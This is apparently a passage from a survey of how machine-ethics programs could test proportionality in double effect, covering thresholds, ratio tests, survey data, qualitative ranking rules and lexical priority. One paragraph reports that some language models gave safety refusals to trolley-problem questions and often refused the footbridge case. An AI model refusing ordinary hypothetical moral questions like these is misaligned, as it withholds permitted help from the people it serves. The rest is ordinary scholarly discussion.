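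The Encyclopedia distinguishes a fixed threshold, which is the same for every prohibition, from a sliding scale, where the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong. For example, stepping on a snail takes less to justify than stepping on a baby. A ratio test is a simple sliding scale because the benefit it requires grows with the harm.

A single example can't show whether somebody's threshold is a ratio or a set margin. Thomas Nagel suggested that killing an innocent person might be permissible to prevent a very large evil, "say the deaths of fifty innocent people". In *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, a defence of thresholds, Cook (2017) reads this as a ratio of about 50 to 1. But the example also fits a margin of 49, since one person is killed and fifty are saved. To justify killing two people, one would have to save 100 under the ratio but only 51 under the margin.

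In *Law, Economics, and Morality*, the legal scholars Zamir and Medina (2010) propose to make such views precise with mathematical threshold functions, which would let economists include moral constraints in their models. A simple threshold function permits an act if *b* − *h* > *T*, where *b* is the benefit and *h* is the harm. If *T* is a constant, this is a margin test. If *T* equals (*k* − 1) × *h*, it is a ratio test, because the benefit must be more than *k* times the harm. *T* could also combine the two, or depend on whether the harm is a means or a side effect. Anyone who writes down such a function has to choose among these options, and someone must still set the numerical values.

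Larry Alexander, a legal philosopher, thinks nobody can set such a threshold without being arbitrary. His *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) criticises the view that consequentialist principles take over once a certain number of lives is at risk. Why should that number be 20, and not 200 or 2,000? In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Michael Moore says the worry is that thresholds are "alien additions" to deontology, which its defenders adopt only to escape counterexamples.

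Ellis (1992) develops the argument in *Deontology and the Arbitrary* with an example in which terrorists will kill their hostages unless you murder someone, and the number of hostages rises from one to 400. Threshold deontologists think the murder is wrong at one and permissible at 400, so it seems there must be a number at which it becomes permissible. But nobody can say why that number should be 27, for example, and the difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary. Ellis rejects the reply that a wise person would use judgement, because judgement must be based on considerations. Deontologists say that murder is wrong in itself, and Ellis sees no common measure for weighing that wrongness against the value of the lives saved.

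He contrasts this with speed limits. People disagree about when a driver may break the limit to get a heart attack patient to hospital, but the limit exists to protect people from death and injury, which is also the driver's reason for breaking it.

A proportionality test for side effects is closer to the speed limit example than to the murder example, because it compares deaths with deaths, and zero is a natural place for the line between a surplus and a deficit. Ellis's problem returns when the test requires more than a bare surplus. If *k* is 2, each death the agent causes counts as two, and the second stands for the wrongness of doing harm, which Ellis says cannot be measured in lives.

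Cook offers two replies. One is that a threshold can be a range. With 50 to 100 lives at stake, for example, both killing and refusing to kill might be permissible, and above 100 killing would be required. He thinks this fits how people's intuitions grow uncertain as the numbers rise. But the proportionality condition determines only what is permissible, so only the bottom of the range matters, and the bottom is as sharp as a single threshold.

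Cook's other reply is that people's considered judgements should set the boundaries. Researchers would collect judgements about many cases and average them separately for each culture. Alexander had already rejected this, writing that even if nearly everyone agreed on 56, he would want a deeper explanation. Cook answers that his theory is meant to systematise common-sense morality, so agreement is all it needs. He also leaves out people who would never kill and people who would always kill for a better outcome, because he thinks they depart from common sense. This makes an average easier to reach but excludes the people who most disagree with having a threshold.

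A programmer could also reply that the bar allows for error. Suppose the true benefit and the true harm may each differ from the modeller's estimate by up to a third. If the estimated harm is 1 and the estimated benefit is 2, the true harm is at most 4/3 and the true benefit is at least 4/3. Requiring a ratio of 2 then guarantees that the action does at least as much good as harm. This gives a reason to choose one ratio over another, and better estimates would justify a lower one. However, it does not explain why Narrow margin should fail, since everyone in that case knows how many people will live and die.

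### Alexander's hostages

Alexander also constructed cases in which a threshold leads to strange results even if everyone accepts the number. Cook describes three of them, in which torturing an innocent person is permissible only if at least 100 lives are at stake. These cases matter to programmers because the results depend on when a program applies the test and what it compares.

In the first, a terrorist has hidden 100 hostages with bombs, and the police torture his innocent mother until he reveals the location of one hostage. Only 99 hostages are then in danger, too few to meet the threshold, so the police have to stop. They have tortured someone to save one person, which the threshold was supposed to forbid. Cook replies that the expected rescue of all 100 justifies the torture throughout. A program would likewise have to test the plan as a whole, because if it repeated the test after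 each step, it would abandon the plan after the first rescue.

The second case has only 99 hostages. The police lure a man in a wheelchair towards the bomb, putting 100 people in danger, and then torture the mother and save everyone. Cook argues that they may not use the man to make the torture permissible, and notes that without the luring he would probably have been injured, not killed. The result therefore depends on the baseline. Compared with doing nothing, the whole plan saves 99 lives and prevents a probable injury, so it falls short of the threshold. But a program that judges the torture as a separate action, after the man is already in danger, would count 100 lives and permit it. A planner that searched for permissible sequences of actions might find this one by itself.

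In the third case, there are again 100 hostages, and the police torture both the terrorist's brother and sister because they are unsure whether torturing one will be enough. Torturing one would have been permissible but torturing two is not, and Alexander asks which of them the police have wronged. A double-effect reasoner would not need to answer this question, because it evaluates the action rather than each victim's complaint, and it would forbid the plan that harms two people.

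### Excessive harm in war

The law of war also has a proportionality rule. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, prohibits attacks if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Like Mangan's condition, the rule applies to side effects, because the treaty separately bans attacks on civilians as such. The rule depends on what the attacker expects, so an attack can be lawful even if it turns out badly.

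The treaty gives no number, and a ratio would be hard to apply because the two sides of the comparison are different kinds of things. One can divide lives saved by lives lost, but to divide the capture of a bridge by eight civilian deaths, one must first decide how many lives the bridge is worth. Mangan also requires a sufficient reason for permitting the harm, whereas the treaty requires only that the harm not be excessive. Mangan's rule therefore counts against an attack whose advantage is neither clearly sufficient nor clearly too small, while the treaty's wording does not.

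Armed forces have sometimes set a limit on expected civilian deaths, above which a commander needs approval from a higher authority. Such a limit is a crude test of proportion because it leaves out the benefit. A limit of three deaths would forbid Narrow margin and Reversed numbers and permit the other four cases. It would also permit three deaths for a trivial gain and forbid four deaths to save a thousand people. An attacker could get round it by splitting one operation into several. The limit makes more sense as a signal that a person should look at the case, and a double-effect reasoner could use it that way.

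None of these rules takes into account whether the attacker could have caused less harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on double effect endorses Michael Walzer's argument that people who cause foreseen harm must accept extra risk themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to keep the harm as small as possible. An attack that saves ten people for each civilian it kills would pass most ratio tests, but on Walzer's view it would still be wrong if the soldiers could have spared the civilians by taking a little more risk.

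### The ratios that people accept

Psychologists usually test moral judgement with one life against five, which reveals little about how many lives people think an action must save to justify the deaths it causes. Ryazanov and colleagues varied the numbers. In their first study, 110 American online workers read about a plan that would save people from a terrorist attack but required the death of one or more bystanders. They rated from −5 to 5 how confident they were that the agent should carry it out, and the researchers counted any rating above zero as a vote to act. In a later study, 616 participants read about a missile heading for a house. A defensive rocket could destroy the missile, but the explosion would kill people in a field below. The table gives the results for the versions in which all outcomes were certain.

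| Scenario | Killed | Saved | Ratio | Would act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attack | 99 | 100 | 1.01 | 27% |
| Terrorist attack | 1 | 2 | 2 | 48% |
| Terrorist attack | 1 | 100 | 100 | 80% |
| Missile | 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 64% |
| Missile | 1 | 2 | 2 | 80% |
| Missile | 1 | 5 | 5 | 86% |

The first two rows have the same number of net survivors, but participants were significantly more confident about killing one to save two than about killing 99 to save 100, which counts against a margin. The researchers then kept the ratio at 2 while raising the numbers from one killed and two saved to 10 and 20, and then to 100 and 200. The share of participants who would act was 49%, 48% and 59% in the terrorist scenario, and 80%, 80% and 77% in the missile scenario. Neither set of differences was statistically significant. With about 130 people each, the studies could have missed a modest effect,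 but any effect of the surplus was clearly smaller than the effect of the ratio.

Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that people were readier to act in the missile scenario because it was more concrete. But the scenarios also differ in how the deaths come about. The terrorist plan cannot work unless the bystander dies, so that death looks like a means, whereas the people in the field die as a side effect of redirecting the missile. The missile results are therefore the better guide to the proportionality condition, and they suggest a low bar. Nearly two-thirds of the participants thought the agent should kill four people to save five, as in Narrow margin, which a program with *k* set at 2 would forbid. The share might have been higher if the researchers had asked what the agent *may* do, since some people could think an action permissible without thinking that the agent should perform it.

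The researchers also replaced one certain death with a 1% chance of a hundred deaths, and made similar substitutions, but people's answers hardly changed. This fits the practice of multiplying a harm by its probability. Uncertainty about the benefits had a larger effect. In another study, with 603 participants, the deaths were certain and the rescue was not, and the researchers again kept the expected numbers constant. Support for acting fell from 84% when the rescue was certain to succeed to 40% when it had only a 1% chance of success. A ratio test using expected values would treat all these versions the same, so it would be more permissive about speculative benefits than the participants were.

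Other experiments also suggest that the ratio matters. In *Efficient Kill–Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism*, Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014) tested whether people need to think hard before accepting a killing that saves more lives. In one experiment they gave some participants a demanding mental task to do at the same time, and in two others they put some under time pressure. They found that accepting the killing could become effortless when the ratio was favourable enough, for example one killed to save 500. Ryazanov and colleagues object that in some of the scenarios the victim would have died anyway. Under HERA's but-for test, such a death would not count as a harm, so those scenarios cannot show how much benefit people require before they accept a harm.

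Engelmann and Waldmann studied side effects in *Moral Reasoning with Multiple Effects* by keeping the harm constant and varying the benefit. They found that people's views on whether the action was justified depended on the ratio of those helped to those harmed. These views also depended on the type of change, which a headcount alone would miss. Engelmann and Waldmann later developed a computational model of judgements about actions with several outcomes in *How to weigh lives* (2022).

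Such results do not directly give a value of *k*. Each participant in the missile study saw only one version, so we cannot infer anyone's personal threshold from the percentages. Support could rise with the ratio because people have different thresholds, which is how Ryazanov and colleagues interpret it. It could also rise because everyone is unsure and a better ratio makes the choice easier.

The other obstacle is that people may not value lives in proportion to their number. In experiments reported in *Psychological Value Theory*, the value participants placed on a group's lives depended heavily on who the people were and very little on how many there were. The researchers could predict choices in moral dilemmas from these values. Someone might therefore refuse to kill one person to save two because she requires more than twice the benefit, or because she doesn't value two lives much more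 than one. A programmer who took both the utilities and the threshold from surveys could count the same reluctance twice. A cross-cultural study, *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations*, attributes differences between cultures to biases in how people decide rather than to how they value lives. If that is right, averaging judgements within each culture, as Cook proposes, might give thresholds that partly reflect those biases.

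Even a perfect measurement of people's moral judgements would not show whether those judgements are right. Ryazanov and colleagues treat common judgements as evidence about moral principles, to be weighed against other evidence, and deny that a majority can make an action permissible. Their results do challenge some philosophers' views, though. About half the participants would kill one person to save two, far fewer than Nagel's fifty, even when the plan required the death.

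### Language models and the numbers

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the numbers killed and saved to measure what ratio a language model requires. Recent work has focused on other influences. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that models give more utilitarian answers when they deliberate in groups than when they answer alone. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) tested four OpenAI models with different wordings of the trolley problem. One of them, GPT-4o, had seemed reluctant to divert the trolley in an earlier study because the question "Should I...?" triggered safety refusals. When asked whether diverting the trolley was morally permissible, all four models gave utilitarian answers. They were less consistent about pushing someone off a footbridge, and often refused to answer.

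In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models all judged it permissible to divert a trolley from five workers to one. If they require a minimum ratio of lives saved to lives lost, it is no higher than 5 in that case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 justified its answer by "a net reduction in suffering and death", which is the reasoning of the net-utility test and would apply equally to killing four people to save five. A researcher could test whether the model accepts that conclusion by changing the one worker in the prompt to four, although Himmelreich's results suggest repeating the question in several wordings before trusting the answer.

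## The view that effects should be ranked, not measured

Totals, margins and ratios all need a number for each effect, and designers often cannot justify the number they choose. Few people could defend valuing a limb at 0.4 of a life rather than 0.3, yet the net-utility test's result in Limbs depends on that choice. A rule that used only the ranking of life above limb would give the same result either way.

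Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon (2014), in *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features*, add practical reasons for ranking effects. Many AI applications have no numerical data about what people value, and people often find rough classes easier to judge than exact amounts. Numbers are also unnecessary when a program can solve a problem rigorously without them.

An ordinary preference ranking is not enough for double effect, because the proportionality condition concerns the act itself. A ranking can show that one option is better than another, but the best option may still be bad. Dubois and colleagues therefore include a neutral point that separates good from bad. They also place pros and cons on a common scale of importance, so that a strong con can outweigh a weak pro.

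### When one fact is proportional to another

In *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier criticised Berreby and colleagues' early program for judging proportionality only by the number of lives saved. In the 2018 version of their own model, Bonnemains and colleagues replaced numbers with a relation between facts. One fact is proportional to another if it is less important than the other or about as important. The modeller decides which pairs of facts qualify.

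Every fact is proportional to itself. Proportionality is also transitive, so if an insult is proportional to a blow, and a blow to a killing, then an insult is proportional to a killing. But it need not hold in both directions. For example, it is proportionate to strike someone who is trying to kill you, but not to kill someone who has struck you.

The words "close to" cause a problem when combined with transitivity. Suppose a designer lists a thousand conditions from death down to a headache, each only slightly milder than the one before. Each is close in importance to the next and therefore proportional to it, so by transitivity a death is proportional to a headache. The designer can avoid this by sorting facts into separate levels and treating two facts as close only when they share a level.

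Most actions have several good and bad effects, so the program also needs a rule for comparing sets of facts. Bonnemains and colleagues offer two:

- **EachForOne** requires every bad fact to be proportional to at least one good fact.
- **OneForEach** requires every good fact to have at least one bad fact that is proportional to it.

Their earlier paper has an example in which the rules give different results. Sam wants to steal some candy. He considers the guilt proportional to the candy, but the punishment disproportionate. The theft fails EachForOne because the punishment is not proportional to anything Sam gains. It passes OneForEach because the candy is the only good fact, and the guilt is proportional to it.

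### The drone dilemma

Bonnemains and colleagues test their model on a military drone ordered to destroy an automated missile launcher that threatens an ammunition factory. Before the drone can attack, the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can block the missile with its own body, which saves the civilians but leaves the launcher able to attack the factory. Or it can destroy the launcher, but then the missile harms the civilians.

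They assume that the loss of the drone, the failure of the mission and the threat to the factory are each proportional to the civilians' safety. Harm to the civilians is proportional to keeping the factory safe, but not to keeping the drone undamaged.

| | Block the missile | Pursue the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Good facts | civilians safe | drone undamaged, launcher destroyed, factory safe |
| Bad facts | drone destroyed, launcher intact, factory threatened | civilians harmed |
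| EachForOne | passes | passes |
| OneForEach | passes | fails |
| Means condition | fails | passes |

Double effect forbids blocking the missile because the drone's destruction is the means of saving the civilians. Bonnemains and colleagues are uneasy about this, since people might expect a machine to sacrifice itself for a human life. Their verdict on pursuing the goal depends on which rule for sets is used, because EachForOne permits it and OneForEach forbids it.

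The drone's survival is enough to make the attack fail OneForEach, because harm to civilians is too serious to be proportional to an undamaged drone. Suppose instead that debris from the launcher destroyed the drone, and that losing a drone is proportional to completing the mission. Every good fact would then have a bad fact proportional to it, so the extra loss would make the attack pass OneForEach and become permissible.

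The choice of baseline matters here too. If the drone did nothing, the missile would still hit the shed. So by HERA's but-for test, pursuing the goal does not cause the harm to the civilians, and this option has no bad effects. Bonnemains and colleagues find a conflict between the two rules because they compare the facts in the final state, including a harm that the drone fails to prevent.

### Testing the two rules

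A modeller can run the six cases by assuming that a death is proportional to saving a life, but not to saving a limb or sparing someone a headache. The modeller can enter each person's fate as a separate fact or each group's fate as one fact.

| Case | EachForOne, one fact per person | OneForEach, one fact per person | Either rule, one fact per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | passes | passes | passes |
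| Narrow margin | passes | passes | passes |
| Headaches | fails | fails | depends on the modeller's ranking |
| Limbs | fails | fails | depends on the modeller's ranking |
| Reversed numbers | passes | passes | fails |
| Push | passes | passes | passes |

With one fact per person, both rules forbid killing someone to spare 3,000 people a headache, which the net-utility test and a ratio of 2 permit. But both rules also permit Reversed numbers, where five people die and one is rescued, because each death is proportional to the rescue. The same would be true of each death if a million people died. If the ranking covers every fact, EachForOne compares only the worst harm with the greatest good, so the number of people makes no difference.

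EachForOne at least responds to added facts in the right direction, since a good fact can never make a passing action fail and a bad fact can never make a failing action pass. Under OneForEach, both can happen. Headaches fails, but it passes if turning the trolley also gives a bystander a headache, because that small harm is proportional to each headache spared. Diversion passes, but it fails if it also spares someone a headache, because no bad fact is minor enough to be proportional to that benefit. An action with only bad effects passes automatically, while one with only good effects fails.

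Bonnemains and colleagues use the same two rules to extend a different relation, the preference for one set of good facts over another. OneForEach makes sense there because it requires the preferred set to contain something better than each item in the other set. In the proportionality relation, the less important set comes first, so the rule works backwards. A programmer who adopts this model should use EachForOne for proportionality.

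Entering each group as one fact gives the expected verdict on Reversed numbers, because a modeller would not list five deaths as proportional to one rescue. Bonnemains and colleagues do this in their version of Push, where "five people are alive" is a single fact and the modeller states that one death is proportional to it, so the modeller has compared one with five before the program runs. For groups of up to 100 people on each side, the modeller must enter 10,000 such comparisons or write a rule that counts people. To rank "three limbs" against "one life", the modeller also needs the judgement that was missing when no one could put a number on a limb.

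The relation can also permit too much harm when groups are involved. Five deaths may be close in importance to four rescues, and the program would then permit an action that kills more people than it saves.

One possible repair is to require that each bad fact be matched with a different good one. Reversed numbers would then fail, since one rescue cannot offset five deaths. Narrow margin would still pass. But an operation that saved a patient's life and caused two minor pains would also fail, because it has two bad facts and only one good one.

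Bonnemains and colleagues accept that their relation depends on the situation and on personal convictions, and that nobody can define it once and for all. They suggest that designers could use other rules for sets or combine several.

### From ranked items to ranked sets

Finding a better rule is harder than it looks. Geist and Endriss (2014), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, explain a theorem that Kannai and Peleg proved in 1984. It concerns sets of possible outcomes, only one of which will occur, when nobody knows how likely each one is. Two requirements seem reasonable:

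- **Dominance:** adding an outcome that is better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one that is worse than everything in it makes the set worse.
- **Independence:** if one set is better than another, adding the same new outcome to both does not reverse their order.

If there are six or more outcomes, no complete and transitive ranking of all the sets satisfies both requirements.

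The proof begins by showing that only the best and worst outcomes in a set can matter. If the outcomes are numbered from 1 (the best) to 6 (the worst), dominance puts {2, 3} above {3}, so after adding 1 to both, {1, 2, 3} must be at least as good as {1, 3}. Dominance also puts {1, 2} below {1}, so after adding 3 to both, {1, 2, 3} can't be better than {1, 3}. So the two sets are equally good, and the same reasoning works for larger sets.

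Now suppose that {3} is better than {2, 5}. Adding 6 to both makes {3, 6} at least as good as {2, 5, 6}. Since outcomes in the middle make no difference, {3, 4, 5, 6} is at least as good as {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. This violates dominance, because the larger set adds a better outcome. So {2, 5} must be at least as good as {3}, and therefore better than {4}. Adding 1 to both and filling in the middle makes {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4}, which also violates dominance, because the larger set only adds a worse outcome.

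Geist and Endriss used a computer to search for more conflicts of this kind. They tested combinations of 20 requirements from the literature on up to eight outcomes and found 84 impossibility theorems. One of them rules out a combination of requirements that other researchers had claimed was consistent.

The theorem applies to a program that knows which outcomes are possible but has no probabilities for them. Such a program may be able to avoid the conflict, because it only has to rank the sets of outcomes that its options could lead to. Whether this helps depends on which sets it excludes. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (2021) points out that excluding a set that contains both the best and the worst outcome does not help, because the proof never uses such a set.

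The theorem does not apply directly to effects that occur together. Saving a life and sparing someone a headache is better than saving a life alone, but dominance would rank the combination lower because a spared headache is the lesser good. Dubois and colleagues describe a similar conflict between two principles for such effects. Under the first, weak considerations are negligible beside strong ones, so a group is only as important as its strongest member. Saving a life then ranks equal to saving a life and sparing a headache. Under the second, adding the same effect to both sides of a comparison should not remove a difference between them. Since sparing a headache is better than doing nothing, saving a life and sparing a headache should rank above saving a life alone. Except in special cases, a complete and transitive ranking cannot satisfy both principles.

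### Levelwise tallying

Dubois and colleagues avoid this conflict by counting. In levelwise tallying, the decision-maker sorts pros and cons into levels of importance and starts at the highest level. Each option's score is its number of pros minus its number of cons at that level. The option with the higher score wins, and if the scores are equal, the decision-maker moves down a level. Dubois and colleagues still consider this a qualitative method, because a pro cancels a con of the same strength without anyone having to measure that strength.

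*Qualitative Heuristics for Balancing the Pros and Cons* (Bonnefon, Dubois and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the method with Emma, who is choosing between two films. One is by her favourite director, a strong pro, but it is dubbed and has terrible reviews, two strong cons. The other is showing at a distant cinema, a strong con, but it has three weak pros: it is a comedy, it features an actress she likes, and it is based on a book she enjoyed. Both films score −1 at the higher level, but the second wins by 3 to 0 at the lower level.

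Bonnefon and colleagues compared this method with seven others by asking 62 adults to make 33 choices about trading stamps from an invented country. Some stamps were rare and others common, but the participants did not know their prices. Levelwise tallying predicted 77% of the answers on average and was the most accurate method for every participant.

One choice shows why both levels and counting matter. Participants could give up one rare stamp, or give up two rare stamps and receive four common ones. A method that counts all stamps equally ranks the second option higher, and one that uses only the strongest argument on either side ranks the two equally. Levelwise tallying ranks the first option higher, and 86% of participants preferred it.

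One can use the method as a proportionality test by comparing an action with doing nothing, which scores zero at every level. If lives, limbs and headaches have separate levels, Diversion and Push score 4 at the highest level, Narrow margin scores 1 and Reversed numbers scores −4. Headaches and Limbs both score −1, since each involves a death and saves no life. The test therefore permits Diversion, Narrow margin and Push and forbids the other three. Unlike EachForOne, it distinguishes Diversion from Reversed numbers without a separate entry for each group.

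These verdicts depend on the levels, which give higher goods strict priority over lower ones. If limbs and lives shared a level, Limbs would score 2 and pass, and so would killing one person to save two people's limbs. With separate levels, no number of saved limbs can justify a death. The designer no longer has to choose between 0.3 and 0.4, but must still decide whether limbs and lives share a level, and both options are extreme.

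The stamp experiment does not settle that choice, because no participant had to weigh more than four common stamps against a rare one. Even at four to one, 21% refused to give up the common stamps for the rare one. Participants might have abandoned strict levels if the trade had involved 3,000 common stamps.

The method also did badly when a strong pro faced an equally strong con. It predicts that people will be indifferent between swapping one rare stamp for another and doing nothing. Only 35% were indifferent, while 34% preferred to do nothing and 28% could not decide. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that people may value what they already own more highly, or may give strong cons extra weight in general. If the second explanation is right and extends to moral choices, people would accept a serious harm only for a more than equal benefit, which is what a ratio test requires. Levelwise tallying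 does not require this. If an action killed 100 people, saved 100 others and spared someone a headache, the effects would tie at the highest level and the action would pass because it prevented the headache.

### Turning levels back into numbers

Dubois and colleagues also prove that levelwise tallying is equivalent to adding up utilities that are far enough apart. A single item at any level must weigh more than all the considerations below that level combined. Headaches involves 3,001 people, so a headache could count as 1, a limb as 3,001 and a life as 3,001 squared, or 9,006,001. The 3,000 spared headaches then cannot outweigh the death, and the net-utility test gives the same verdict as levelwise tallying.

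A program such as HERA could therefore apply levelwise tallying without changing its formula. The designer would still not have to defend the exact weights, because any weights spaced widely enough give the same verdicts. But the spacing has to increase with the number of people. With the weights above, about nine million headaches would outweigh a death, so the program would need new weights for a larger population.

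### The three grades of constitutional law

Courts also use levels when they decide whether a law restricts a right too much. The legal philosopher Alexy argues in *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003) that judges can grade both the interference with a right and the importance of the reason for interfering as light, moderate or serious. Of the nine possible combinations, the right prevails in three, the opposing reason prevails in three, and three are ties.

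One of Alexy's examples is a German decision on health warnings for tobacco products. The Federal Constitutional Court considered the warnings a minor interference with the producers' freedom to pursue their profession, while the health risks weighed heavily, so the warnings were clearly justified. In another case, the satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic army officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court ordered it to pay damages, which Alexy treats as a serious interference with free expression. The Constitutional Court found damages for the first insult disproportionate, because the insult was part of a running joke about surnames and did moderate harm at most. The Court let the damages for the second stand because that insult was a serious attack on the officer's dignity.

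On this scale, the second insult produces a tie between two serious interferences. Alexy says balancing cannot determine the answer in a tie, which leaves room for discretion. A double-effect reasoner would face ties all the time. Killing one person and killing five are both serious, as are saving one and saving five, so Diversion and Reversed numbers get the same grades. A modeller could grade five deaths as more serious than one, but would again have to count the deaths before the program ran.

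Finer grades would help a little. Alexy divides each grade into three, so an interference can be at the top of the moderate range, for example. He advises against dividing the grades again because nobody could understand, let alone justify, a label such as "seriously slightly moderate".

He denies that anyone can measure these interferences on a continuous scale, yet he expresses the comparison as a formula. He assigns light, moderate and serious interferences the values 1, 2 and 4, then divides the interference with one principle by the interference with the other. A result above 1 favours the first principle, and a result below 1 favours the second. Used this way, the formula only shows which interference has the higher grade, so any other numbers in the same order would favour the same principle.

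The numbers start to matter when Alexy accounts for the reliability of the evidence. He multiplies by 1 if a factual assumption is certain, by ½ if it is plausible and by ¼ if it is merely not evidently false. He applies this to the Court's decision to uphold a ban on cannabis. The ban certainly restricted liberty, while the evidence that it was needed to protect public health was only plausible. Even if the danger to health was serious, the case for the ban comes to 4 × ½ = 2. Alexy concludes that the Court must have considered the restriction on liberty moderate at most.

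This conclusion depends on the values he chose. If the grades counted as 1, 2 and 3, the health side would be 3 × ½ = 1.5. A moderate restriction, at 2, would then outweigh it, which would imply that the Court considered the restriction light. Both sets of numbers preserve the ranking, but multiplication also depends on the ratios between the grades' values.

Sartor, in *The Logic of Proportionality*, accepts that weighing values involves quantities. He argues that people, like other animals, can process approximate magnitudes without numerals. Załuski, in *Remarks on Giovanni Sartor's Paper, The Logic of Proportionality*, describes such reasoning as "quantitative but non-numerical".

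Sartor holds that the laws of arithmetic still apply to these magnitudes. Suppose a company would lose 100 by dropping an old product and gain 150 from a new one, for a net gain of 50. Managers who compared this net gain with the loss of 100 would count the loss twice and wrongly reject the change. People who use only words such as "large" and "small" can make the same mistake. Anyone who asks whether the *net* good of an action is at least as great as the harm in effect requires the good to be at least twice the harm, perhaps without meaning to.

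Sartor says that if a law promotes some values and sets back none, we can tell that it is an improvement from the direction of each change, without knowing the size. But the proportionality condition matters only when an action also does harm. When a gain in one value comes with a loss in another, Sartor says we need amounts that we can add and subtract, so a ranking alone would not be enough for his method.

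### Rankings that form a circle

A program could try to avoid measuring the size of effects by asking only whether more people gain than lose. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show how this can produce inconsistent rankings. In their hypothetical example, patients with latent tuberculosis have six possible outcomes, from worst to best: death, tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics, tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics, latent tuberculosis, a cure with side effects, and a cure without them.

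| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop resistance to strong antibiotics | 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop resistance to weak antibiotics | 1/6 recover without side effects |

Nobody can observe how the same patient would do under two treatments, so these figures give only a range for the share of patients who would benefit from switching. Between half and two-thirds would do better on strong antibiotics than on no antibiotics. Between half and two-thirds would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But between two-thirds and five-sixths would do better on no antibiotics than on weak ones.

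A program that permits a switch when at least as many patients gain as lose would allow a hospital to move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and later from strong to weak ones. But it would forbid moving directly from no treatment to weak antibiotics, although the patients would end up with the same treatment. Sawant and Stensrud trace the problem to counting small and large benefits equally, so that escaping death and avoiding side effects each count as one gain.

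Levelwise tallying is transitive, so it cannot produce such a circle. If death is the only effect at the highest level, withholding treatment ranks last because it is the only option under which anyone dies. It would still rank last even if only one untreated patient in a million died and everyone who took antibiotics became seriously ill.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which always give a consistent order, but that order depends on the utilities assigned to the outcomes. If the six outcomes count as 1 to 6, all three treatments average 3.5. If they count as 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics average 6, weak antibiotics 5 and no treatment about 4.2. If they count as 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order of the treatments is reversed. All three sets of utilities rank the outcomes the same way, and Sawant and Stensrud note that a suitable set can put the treatments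 in any order.

A more cautious program could give a verdict only when every set of utilities that fits the ranking leads to the same verdict. In Diversion and Narrow margin, the total is positive for any positive value of a life, and in Reversed numbers it is always negative. In Headaches and Limbs, the total can be positive or negative, depending on how much less a headache or a limb is worth than a life. In those two cases the program would leave the decision to a person and return "undetermined", a verdict that Bonnemains and colleagues include in their model.

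## The view that some goods always take priority over others

Many people would not accept "undetermined" as the answer in Headaches. They think it is wrong to let someone die to spare 3,000 people a headache, or even three million, whatever a headache turns out to be worth. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) states the general idea that nobody should sacrifice a person's life for the trivial pleasures of others, however many would benefit. On this view, life has lexical priority over such pleasures, meaning that no amount of the lower good makes up for any loss of the higher one. The term comes from dictionaries, where every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B, whatever letters follow.

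If a program adds up utilities, enough headaches will outweigh a death, however little each headache counts. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection about injuries in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which they say does not match intuition. Spacing the weights more widely could reproduce levelwise tallying, but only up to a certain number of people.

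### Humans before property

Bonnemains and colleagues build strict priority into their model with categories they call fields. The modeller assigns each fact to a field, such as "humans" or "goods" (meaning property), and ranks the fields. Any good fact in a higher field then ranks above any good fact in a lower one. The order reverses for bad facts, so any loss of property is preferable to any harm to humans.

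Fields apply only to the utilitarian principle, which otherwise cannot decide what the drone should do. If civilians cannot be compared with a drone and a factory, the principle returns "undetermined" for both options. Once humans rank above property, it permits blocking the missile and forbids pursuing the launcher, because the civilians' safety ranks above each thing the drone would lose by protecting them.

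Fields would also change the proportionality verdict if a designer used them in that condition. Under a strict ranking of humans over property, no harm to humans could be proportional to saving a building, so pursuing the launcher would fail even the more lenient EachForOne rule. Blocking the missile already violates the means condition, so double effect would then forbid both of the drone's options.

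Bonnemains and colleagues worry that a higher field takes priority "whatever the magnitude of facts". A civilian's bruise would count for more than the loss of the factory. The modeller's choice of facts also matters a great deal, since adding "the factory's workers are alive" would bring the factory's fate into the human field.

Fields that record only whether a loss falls on people or property do not help with Headaches, because a death and a headache both happen to people. To forbid killing one person to spare others a headache, a program also has to rank what people lose.

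### The superiority relation

Gervois, Bourgne and Lesot (2023) propose such a ranking in *Différentiation des modalités du Bien*. They represent an action as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each value at stake, such as human life or the pleasure of eating chocolate. A higher entry means the action does better by that value. The designer states which values are superior to which. This ranking must be a strict partial order. If life is superior to pleasure, pleasure cannot be superior to life. If life is superior to health and health to pleasure, life must be superior to pleasure. The order is partial because the designer may leave some pairs of values unranked.

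An action *a* is ethically preferable to an action *b* if two things are true:

- *a* does better than *b* on at least one value.
- For every value on which *a* does worse than *b*, there is a superior value on which *a* does better.

In one example, a doctor can either save one patient or give chocolate to eleven. Saving the patient is worth 10 for human life and 0 for pleasure, so its vector is (10, 0). Giving out chocolate is worth 0 for human life and 1 for each patient's pleasure, so its vector is (0, 11).

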